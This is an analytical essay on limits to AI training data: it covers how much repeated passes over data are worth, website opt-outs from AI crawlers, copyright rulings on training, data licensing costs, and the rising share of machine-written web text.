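Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes. Fitting the formula to 182 of the runs gave R* = 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. Four passes mean three extra ones, and they are worth

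1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 3.7 fresh datasets.

Sixteen passes over a dataset are worth about 10.6 fresh datasets of the same size, and the sixteenth pass adds only 0.39 of a dataset. No number of passes is worth more than about 16.4 fresh datasets.

A direct comparison supports the low end of this curve. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once. On 19 language tasks, repetition made no significant difference up to about four passes. Replacing half of the text with Python code didn't hurt performance on these tasks either, so Muennighoff and colleagues expected that doubling the data with code and then training on it four times could substitute for eight times as much text.

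Villalobos and colleagues read these results as a gain of between 3 and 15 times. They cut the upper end to 5 because a gain of 15 would require an extremely inefficient training run. By the formula, a gain of 5 takes between five and six passes, which is a modest assumption. If demand for text grows 2.2 times a year, as in the worked example for the 300 trillion tokens, training on all the text four times instead of once postpones the shortage by only about 1.7 years. Even the ceiling of 16.4 datasets would postpone it by only three and a half years.

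### When repetition does harm

In this formula, an extra pass may not help a model, but it can't make the model worse. Real models can overfit, fitting the peculiarities of their training text so closely that they get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in, for example, models whose loss began to rise partway through 44 passes. They excluded most such runs when fitting the formula because it can't describe them.

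*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) studied overfitting by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell over the early passes over the data and then rose. Making the model larger also eventually stopped helping. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even with the best number of passes for each.

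Much of the trouble came from too little weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorize incidental details of the text. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but 3.2 worked best for the two largest models. Once Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, the loss fell steadily as models grew. A curve fitted to these results levels off at 3.43, while the best model with standard settings reached 3.75.

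Kim and colleagues got better results by training several models from different random starts and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the limit of 3.43 estimated from the curve for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, and separately trained models learn different ones.

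They estimated that their best recipe needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one. That estimate is for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models, and it comes from fitting curves to the limits of other fitted curves. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less data. This saving is in addition to the benefit of ordinary repetition, since the standard recipe also made several passes over the data.

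It also takes far more compute. A compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens has about 10 million parameters, while the ensemble has 7 billion. If each member made 16 passes, as their rule for ensembles implies, training took about 11,000 times as much compute as training the compute-optimal model for one pass. The finished system can be smaller, though. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on real text mixed with the output of an eight-model ensemble, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

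In a test closer to commercial practice, they continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model that used all 73 billion averaged 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the model with more data used the original training settings. Using smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

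Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built overfitting into the formula itself. The simplest version of their loss formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh. The last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of extra passes and with parameters per unique token. With the standard weight decay, P is about 0.023, so the penalty for four passes over a dataset with five unique tokens per parameter adds 0.014 to the loss. For a model ten times as large on the same dataset, it adds 0.14.

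Lovelace and colleagues tested this on models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, with 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 passes. The penalty accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated data. The effective-data formula, refitted to the same runs, accounted for 58%, with an R* of 7.8 instead of 15.39. Raising weight decay to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, which fits Kim and colleagues' findings, but it made models trained on the text only once slightly worse.

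Ignoring the penalty can make a model worse, even with more compute. With 500 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues doubled the compute budget and followed the original formula, which treats repeated tokens as new. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) worsened from 18.95 to 20.44. When they instead spent the larger budget on a model with 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes over the data, perplexity fell to 17.73.

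### Models that can read the same text hundreds of times

Every model discussed so far predicts text from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in a random share of a passage's tokens, using the visible tokens on either side. The hidden tokens change on each pass, so the model gets a different exercise each time it reads the same sentence.

This makes repetition far more useful. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive ones, the largest with 2.5 billion parameters, for up to 800 passes over the data. On 100 million unique tokens, the autoregressive models did best after 50 passes, while the diffusion models did best after 500 and still showed no sign of overfitting. The fitted R* for diffusion was about 500, which makes 100 passes over one dataset worth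 about as much as a single pass over 91 fresh datasets of the same size.

Those are fresh datasets for a diffusion model, though, which learns less from a single pass than an ordinary model does. Earlier studies found that it needs up to 16 times as much compute to match an ordinary model when both read everything once. It overtakes the ordinary model only after the data has been repeated many times. The ordinary models in this comparison also used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found much too low for heavily repeated text, so the experiment probably overstates diffusion's advantage. Its 100 million tokens are also less than 1/300,000 of the dataset used to train Qwen3. Diffusion looks promising for a language or a specialty with very little text, but the experiment is weak evidence about whether it would help a developer that has already collected most of the web.

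### More passes or a larger model

Researchers disagree about how to spend extra compute when the amount of text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues discounted excess parameters in a similar way to repeated tokens, reasoning that a model too large for its data gains little from its extra size. The fitted ceiling was 5.3 for parameters and 15.39 for tokens, so they advised developers to increase the number of passes over the text faster than the size of the model.

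Lovelace and colleagues advise the opposite and trace the conflict to the constants. Muennighoff and colleagues had derived theirs from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, but these constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs, which involve no repetition. Refitting the constants to those single-pass runs raised this to 99%. It also raised the ceiling for parameters from 5.3 to more than 3,000, which in effect removes the discount. With the refitted constants, the same data favored larger models and fewer passes.

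This criticism of the formula is convincing, but it doesn't refute the experiment behind the original advice. Muennighoff and colleagues followed their formula to train a model on 25 billion unique tokens. The model had 27% fewer parameters than one trained according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, made more passes over the data, and reached a lower loss. The tests by Lovelace and colleagues all favored larger models, but none used more than 500 million unique tokens. The best choice may well differ between the two scales.

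Researchers also dispute whether large models tolerate less repetition than small ones. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) let R* vary with model size and the number of fresh tokens per parameter. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and found that R* falls as either quantity rises. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their constants give an R* of about 19 for the smallest model and about 4 for the largest. By extrapolation, they concluded that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about that much data, and that larger models should make fewer passes. They found a steeper decline for paraphrased text, which is another way to stretch a dataset.

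In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) looked up, for each run with repetition, how many fresh tokens a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss in one pass, rather than inferring the worth of repeated text from a fitted formula. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text. The average worth of all the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check did worse than a single pass over the same text.

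They also found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh text, grows almost in proportion to R·N/U, the same quantity as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. A large model therefore tolerates less repetition mainly when it has too little unique text for its size, which explains why earlier studies seemed to conflict about the effect of model size. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, N/U grew with the model, and the best number of passes fell from 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the unique text along with the model, the best number stayed close to 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

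Chai and Xiong contradict Qin and colleagues on the effect of tokens per parameter. They found that a repeated token is worth more when a model of a given size has more text, while Qin and colleagues found that it is worth less. Chai and Xiong include repeats when they count tokens per parameter, and Qin and colleagues do not, but this can't explain the disagreement because the two counts rise together for a fixed number of passes. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to the use of a fitted formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the loss causes a large error in the estimate of how much fresh text would have produced it.

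One rough way to compare all these results is by the number of passes after which repeats are worth, on average, half as much as fresh text. In the effective-data formula, this happens when R is about 1.6 times R*.

| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Passes until repeats average half the worth of fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 25 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 1 billion | 13 |
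| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 1 billion | 23 |
| Qin and colleagues, 600 million parameters, 20 fresh tokens each | 600 million | 7 |
| Chai and Xiong | 361 million | 4 to 10 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion models | 2.5 billion | 800 |

Some of this spread comes from training settings. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their numbers are probably lower than a carefully tuned run would give. Muennighoff and colleagues' number is high partly because they left out runs that overfitted. For ordinary models, the results agree much more closely on the first few passes than on later ones.

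The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of returning to it on the next pass, raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, a very large increase. Code tolerates less repetition than books, apparently because it is more predictable. Splitting the text into tokens differently on each pass helped only from eight passes onward, which suggests that left-to-right models can also benefit from some of the variety that diffusion models get automatically.

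### From small models to the frontier

The largest model in these controlled comparisons had 8.7 billion parameters and was trained on 44 billion unique tokens. Qwen3's dataset is about 800 times larger. Meta trained Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, for 4.25 passes over its data, and it improved throughout. This at least shows that repetition did not ruin a large model, but nobody trained a copy of Galactica on fresh text for comparison.

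The 8.7-billion-parameter model also provides a rough test of the more pessimistic extrapolation. Qin and colleagues' constants imply that its four passes should have raised the loss by about 2% over fresh text, but the measured increase was 0.5%. This suggests that repeated text may lose less of its value in large models than Qin and colleagues expect, although the two experiments used different text and split it into tokens differently.

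Suppose a model with a trillion parameters reads 20 trillion unique tokens four times. Qin and colleagues' constants make those four passes worth only 1.2 fresh datasets of that size, while Muennighoff and colleagues' R* makes them worth 3.7. Yet by Qin and colleagues' constants, using repeats instead of 80 trillion fresh tokens would raise the loss by only about 0.003 bits per byte, and Chai and Xiong's formula gives nearly the same increase. The loss curve is so flat by then that fresh text would hardly lower the loss either. These extrapolations deserve little trust, because the model is hundreds of times larger than any that either group trained. They do show that repeated tokens can be nearly worthless in a training run where repetition does almost no damage.

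Four passes is therefore a reasonable assumption for a frontier developer that increases its unique text along with its models. It also supports most of the reuse, at most fivefold, that the figure of 300 trillion tokens allows for. A developer that keeps enlarging its models on a fixed body of text should expect less from repetition. Developers often repeat only their best sources, such as Wikipedia, which seems safe in moderation. When Chai and Xiong drew half of the training tokens from a subset that each model trained on twice, the loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Training on the subset eight times raised the loss by several times as much, though the increase was smaller for a model with 1.2 billion parameters than for one with 45 million.

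Ensembles and heavy weight decay could get more out of the same text, but at the frontier they would require too much compute to be practical. A compute-optimal run on 18 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Applying Kim and colleagues' five-model recipe at the same proportions would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, some twenty times as much as the run that Villalobos and colleagues expected to use up the whole stock of text. Their best single model needed about half as much data, but roughly 1,100 times as much compute, as one compute-optimal pass.

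## Permission to use data and what it costs

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens measures how much text exists. The second premise is that developers may lawfully use that text at a price they can afford. They may be unable to train on a text because a website blocks the program that tries to fetch it, the law forbids copying it, or its owner charges more than they can pay. A pirated novel, for example, is generally unlawful to copy even though it is easy to fetch. An old book may be free to use but impossible to download because nobody has scanned it.

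### How a website refuses a crawler

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies. A site's owner can use a text file named robots.txt to tell specific crawlers which parts of the site they should avoid. For example, a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of OpenAI's training data can name GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and disallow the whole site.

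A robots.txt file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, note that the file is not legally enforceable, although all major search engines respect it. AI crawlers are less reliable. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, cites a finding by Kim, Bock and colleagues that crawlers obey strict instructions less often than lenient ones. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol, describes an August 2025 report by the network company Cloudflare that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler. According to Cloudflare, Perplexity used programs that didn't identify themselves and kept changing network addresses.

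Owners also need to know each crawler's name to block it. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic doesn't recognize, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler it runs.

More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare's network, which can enforce an owner's refusal by blocking a crawler's request before it reaches the site. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, according to Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). In *Your site, your rules*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Lee and Becker announced stricter defaults from 15 September 2026. On new domains, Cloudflare now blocks training crawlers and user-directed agents from pages that display ads, unless the owner chooses otherwise. It still admits search crawlers. Lee and Becker said that crawlers used for both search and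 training, including Google's, would count as training crawlers. An owner who blocks training therefore risks disappearing from Google's results, unless the owner opts out of that change.

Owners can also charge for access. Under Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system, launched in 2025, a crawler must pay the owner's price to get a page. By June 2026, owners could keep some pages free and vary the price from one request to another (Cloudflare, 2026).

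### How much of the web has closed

Longpre and colleagues provided the baseline by examining about 14,000 domains behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample was the 2,000 domains that contributed the most tokens to each dataset, or 3,950 after removing overlaps. The other was 10,000 domains drawn at random from the ten million found in all three. For each domain, they retrieved archived copies of robots.txt and the terms of service for each month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token as restricted if its domain barred at least one AI developer or web archive from the entire site.

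The restricted share of all tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among the news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. The share began to rise steeply just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate crawler names for AI training, which let site owners refuse those crawlers specifically.

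This measure overstates how much any one developer lost. In the largest C4 domains, owners barred OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. New restrictions in robots.txt also don't affect existing copies, so people can still use C4, which comes from a crawl in April 2019.

Even at face value, the loss is small compared with the growth in demand. If demand for text grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, losing 7% of the stock brings the date of full use forward by about a month. Between 45% and 55% of tokens came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling or some uses of the content, but losing even half of the stock would bring that date forward by only about ten months.

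The kind of text that sites withhold from AI crawlers matters more than the amount. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. By May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, while 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. A developer that obeys robots.txt can still collect plenty of text about current events, but the average quality will be lower.

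Newer surveys count sites rather than tokens, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, while 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot. Opt-outs are much less common among ordinary sites. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found opt-outs on 0.70% of German sites and 3.82% of Czech sites, with the other countries in between. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out.

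Many of the owners who appear to have refused did not make that decision themselves. Lawenda attributes 78% of Czech opt-outs to companies that write robots.txt for their customers, mainly Shoptet, a platform for online shops. He checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that 23 had gained the same opt-out line between August and September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84%. When a company switches on an opt-out by default, it appears on 60% to 95% of its customers' sites, compared with at most 2.1% when owners must switch it on themselves.

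A few companies could therefore close a large part of the web, or reopen it, within weeks. Cloudflare's new defaults may already be closing some of it, but Lawenda's count misses blocking done inside a network because it doesn't appear in robots.txt. The count is also low because he took his list of sites from Common Crawl, whose crawler obeys robots.txt and so rarely records a site that bars it. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list.

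### Court rulings in the United States

A developer that has fetched a page still needs a legal basis for copying it. In the United States this is usually fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. To decide whether it applies, a judge considers why the copier used the work, what kind of work it is, what share of it the copier took, and whether the copying could reduce what the owner earns from it. Training cases depend mainly on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms the original's market.

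Judge William Alsup gave developers their clearest victory in June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic. He held that fair use covered both training Anthropic's Claude models on books and scanning printed books the company had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025. It also doesn't cover what Claude writes.

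Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by thirteen authors over the Llama models, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that AI output would flood the market for their books. He added that copying protected works to train AI without permission will often be illegal, and that companies will generally need to pay copyright holders to use their work. The ruling applies only to those thirteen authors, so others could bring the same claim with better evidence.

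On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, holding that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw material was not fair use. Westlaw is a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, and its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. ROSS, a start-up, trained a competing search engine on roughly 25,000 memos that a contractor had built from those headnotes. The court ruled against ROSS because its tool served much the same purpose as Westlaw. ROSS could also have used the underlying judicial opinions, which were freely available. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the case now returns to Delaware for a trial on damages and the remaining issues.

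ROSS's tool could only return existing passages, and the court expressly distinguished it from generative AI. The court's treatment of licences may still affect chatbot cases. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Third Circuit counted harm to a potential market for headnotes as training data, even though Thomson Reuters had sold no such licences. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost fees of this kind. Chhabria reasoned that the argument is circular, because a developer deprives an owner of a fee only if it owed one, which is what the court has to decide. Baker Botts suggests that the rulings can be reconciled if evidence about licences matters only once a court has found that the training was not transformative.

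The largest pending case may test this. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a dozen similar suits have since joined it before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the question of fair use without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside parties, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The publishers claim 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The US government has sided with OpenAI. Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

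### Opt-outs in Europe

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For online content, the owner can make this reservation by "machine-readable means". The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and comply with these reservations. An instruction in robots.txt, which is otherwise only a request, can therefore have legal force in the EU.

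The same law requires these developers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The summary could help site owners find out which developers have used their content, though it won't list every article.

Nobody has settled what counts as a valid reservation. German law requires a machine-readable form, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law specifies no form. In one case, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg said it was disputed whether a sentence in ordinary language is enough. If such sentences count, a good deal more text might be off limits, depending on how specific they must be. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms covering about half of all tokens contain some restriction. Lawenda looked only for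 terms that reserve rights against data mining or AI training, and estimates that fewer than one site in a thousand has them.

The EU's highest court may soon give guidance in Like Company v. Google Ireland, a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, wrote that the mining exception would in principle cover training language models, provided that the developer had lawful access to the works and the rightsholder had not reserved its rights. But he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, as Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains. His opinion doesn't bind the court. In *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), Landauro and Foo expected a ruling within months.

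The United Kingdom has postponed its decision. In late 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception for AI with an opt-out, but only 3% of more than 10,000 respondents supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). In March 2026 ministers withdrew their preference for the exception without choosing a replacement. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee was still asking what they intended to do.

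### The price of a token

Developers already pay for some text. In Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, David Buttle, founder of a coalition of publishers that license content to AI companies, said that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral had signed deals with publishers. It is hard to infer the price of training data from these deals, because one payment may cover several uses, such as quoting articles in a chatbot's answers.

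The Bartz settlement allows a more specific calculation. Its $1.5 billion comes to about $3,000 per work, before fees and costs. If a typical book has 100,000 words, or 125,000 tokens, that is

$3,000 / 125,000 = $0.024 per token,

or $24 billion per trillion tokens. The settlement compensates owners for past piracy and gives Anthropic no licence for the future, so a negotiated price could be far lower. It does show what the text might cost if every owner had to be paid like these authors.

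Alsup's ruling let Anthropic buy a printed book, scan it and train on the result, so lawful access could cost the price of one copy. By comparison, a website using pay per crawl might charge, for example, a cent per page, and an average page holds about 1,700 tokens.

| Basis of payment | Assumption | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz settlement | $3,000 per book | $24 billion |
| Buying one copy | $20 per book, without the cost of scanning | $160 million |
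| Pay per crawl | 1 cent per page | $6 million |

The highest price is about 4,000 times the lowest, so what developers can afford depends heavily on what the law requires them to pay for. At the settlement's rate, a dataset the size of Qwen3's, with 36 trillion tokens, would cost about $860 billion, close to the $965 billion value of Anthropic reported in AP's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). At a cent a page, it would cost about $210 million.

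A developer can pay book prices for a small, valuable collection, but nobody could pay them for the whole web. The settlement covers about 500,000 works, or some 60 billion tokens, which is less than 0.2% of Qwen3's dataset. Training on trillions of tokens therefore depends on most of the text remaining free or very cheap, because of fair use, the European exception, or owners who don't charge.

### Who gains when data is closed

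Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. An article isn't rival, since a thousand developers can train on it without using it up. Once it exists, letting one more developer train on it costs society almost nothing, but any substantial price will keep out some developers who would have made good use of it.

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that a company may keep its data to itself even when sharing would benefit the public more, because sharing also helps rivals that might replace it. Companies training self-driving cars, for example, could each build a better car from their pooled driving data than from their own data alone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the outcome is close to the best possible if consumers own the data about themselves, because they weigh the loss of privacy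 against the payment and have a reason to sell to every interested company instead of just one.

Restrictions on web text also help companies that already have data. A developer that crawled widely before 2023 still has its copies, while a newcomer that obeys robots.txt cannot crawl many of the best news sites. Developers with popular chatbots can also train on users' conversations, where their terms allow it. Large companies can more easily pay for licences or lawyers. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to AP. A start-up defending such a case could run out of money before the court ruled.

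Google has a further advantage because publishers need its search traffic. Lee and Becker say a small site must choose between letting AI companies train on its pages and risking that nobody finds it. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) calls for publishers to be able to block AI services without losing visibility in search. Google says its controls already let publishers opt out.

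Biga (2026) draws on this kind of economics in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for. He argues that easier access for developers always reduces owners' direct benefits, so no rule can maximize both. He favors an opt-out with clear, machine-readable signals, and notes that copyright would still protect authors against a model that reproduces their work. He also estimates that unrestricted access would produce larger economic gains, a conclusion that favors Meta's interests.

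Publishers reply that such arguments assume the article already exists. The data in Jones and Tonetti's model is a by-product of activities such as driving, which people do whether or not anyone buys the data. A newspaper, however, has to pay a reporter before there is anything to copy. If developers are allowed to use its articles for free and readers then get the news from a chatbot, the newspaper has less money for reporting. The Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of using its journalism to build "substitutive products" without paying.

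Some of the best evidence for this comes from the defendants' files, which the Times quotes in its court papers. Microsoft found that links to the Times and the Daily News drew 83% to 93% fewer clicks in its Copilot chatbot than in its Bing search engine, Digiday reports. A Microsoft research director warned of a "doom loop" that would damage the company's models and the web, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called the company's products largely substitutive.

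OpenAI answers that training is transformative and that its models rarely repeat articles. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim passages in 20 million chats. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a chatbot can replace a news story by reporting the same events in different words. Copyright doesn't protect facts. Chhabria's idea of a flooded market matters so much to authors because harm from competing text would count even when none of that text is copied.

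The fall in clicks is strong evidence of lost readers, but it doesn't show how much less people will write. It also comes largely from chatbots that look up current articles, and a licence for training alone might not replace the lost advertising income. Longpre and colleagues expect some small publishers to leave the open web or move behind logins. That would have little effect on the text developers have already collected, but it would reduce the one to five trillion usable tokens that new pages add to Common Crawl each year. A model would learn about recent events from those pages.

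## Machine-written text as training data

New pages add perhaps one to five trillion usable tokens to Common Crawl each year, but people no longer write all of those pages. The third premise is that the growing amount of machine-written text does not spoil the data for the models that train on it. Some of this text enters a crawl without the developer knowing which pages a model wrote. With synthetic data, the developer chooses the model, the instructions and the source material, and can discard bad results.

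### How much of the web is machine-written

Researchers estimate the share with detectors, programs that look for statistical traces of a language model's style. A detector flags some human text by mistake and misses some machine text. If it flags a fraction f of all pages, including a fraction a of the human pages and a fraction c of the machine-written ones, the true machine-written share is

(f − a) / (c − a)

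Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a more elaborate correction of this kind. They scored 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken from January 2019 to August 2026. To measure false alarms, they used pages crawled before 2022, when people still wrote almost everything on the web. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from that period. On labelled test collections, it caught 72.5% of wholly machine-written English but only 36% of machine-written text in other languages. For English, they added a second detector, Binoculars. After correction, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

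The 95% interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. The non-English test collection had no French, Spanish or Japanese, and its machine-written texts came from 2023 models.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on 10,000 English pages from the July 2026 crawl and flagged only 10%. Much of the gap may come from how they counted. Their figure is the raw share of flagged pages, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, estimates the detector's false alarm rate at around 1%. If the detector caught 72.5% of machine text in their study too, the formula gives about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which were 42% of those crawled. If the Pew sample has the same proportion of such pages and AI wrote none of them,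 the share among the rest is about 22%. Counting bilingual pages as English would lower Visokay and colleagues' English figure to about 28%. The two groups also used different cutoffs for flagging a page, which could explain some of the remaining difference.

All these figures describe whole crawls, which include many pages from before ChatGPT. The share among new pages is higher. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them. By mid-2025, its detector, Pangram v3, classified about 35% of new English pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

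The marketing agency Graphite found a still higher share by looking only at articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles. It estimates that about 50% of new articles are mainly machine-written, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite's earlier study used a single detector, Surfer, which had a false-alarm rate of 4.2% according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). That study's estimates were about three percentage points higher on average.

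| Work | Pages counted | Detector | False alarms | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 crawl | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | Corrected for | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, same crawl | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Corrected for | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 crawl | Open Pangram | About 1% | 10% |
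| Bestvater and colleagues | Same crawl, dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | About 1% | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | None in their tests above 50 words | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4% to 1.8% | 50% |

Graphite's plateau is hard to reconcile with the trend in whole crawls. If half of all new pages were machine-written every year, the machine-written share of the whole crawl should rise more slowly as it approached half. Visokay and colleagues found that the rise sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. The recent growth may come mostly from pages that aren't articles, such as product listings.

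If 35% to 50% of the one to five trillion new usable tokens each year are machine-written, only about 0.5 to 3 trillion are human-written. Developers can avoid some of the machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites, and about 6% of pages at .edu and .gov addresses. Dropping every English-only page that Open Pangram flags would cut the machine-written share of those pages from about 33% to 12%, but would also remove 4.5% of the human-written ones. Developers can also keep using crawls from before 2022.

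Dolezal and colleagues also found that pages with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, so a model trained on them would get less variety from the same number of tokens. The pages with AI text also had an average positive sentiment score about twice as high. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors, but the fact-checking relied on 50 annotators and could easily have missed a small link.

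### Model collapse

Loss of variety can build up when models learn from other models' output. A simple example uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. Somebody draws n numbers from it, computes their mean and variance, and uses these to define a new normal distribution. They then draw n new numbers from the new distribution and repeat. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds the expected variance is

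(1 − 1/n)^t

of the original. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds. Even this is an optimistic summary, because a few lucky runs raise the average. In half of all runs, less than about 13% remains.

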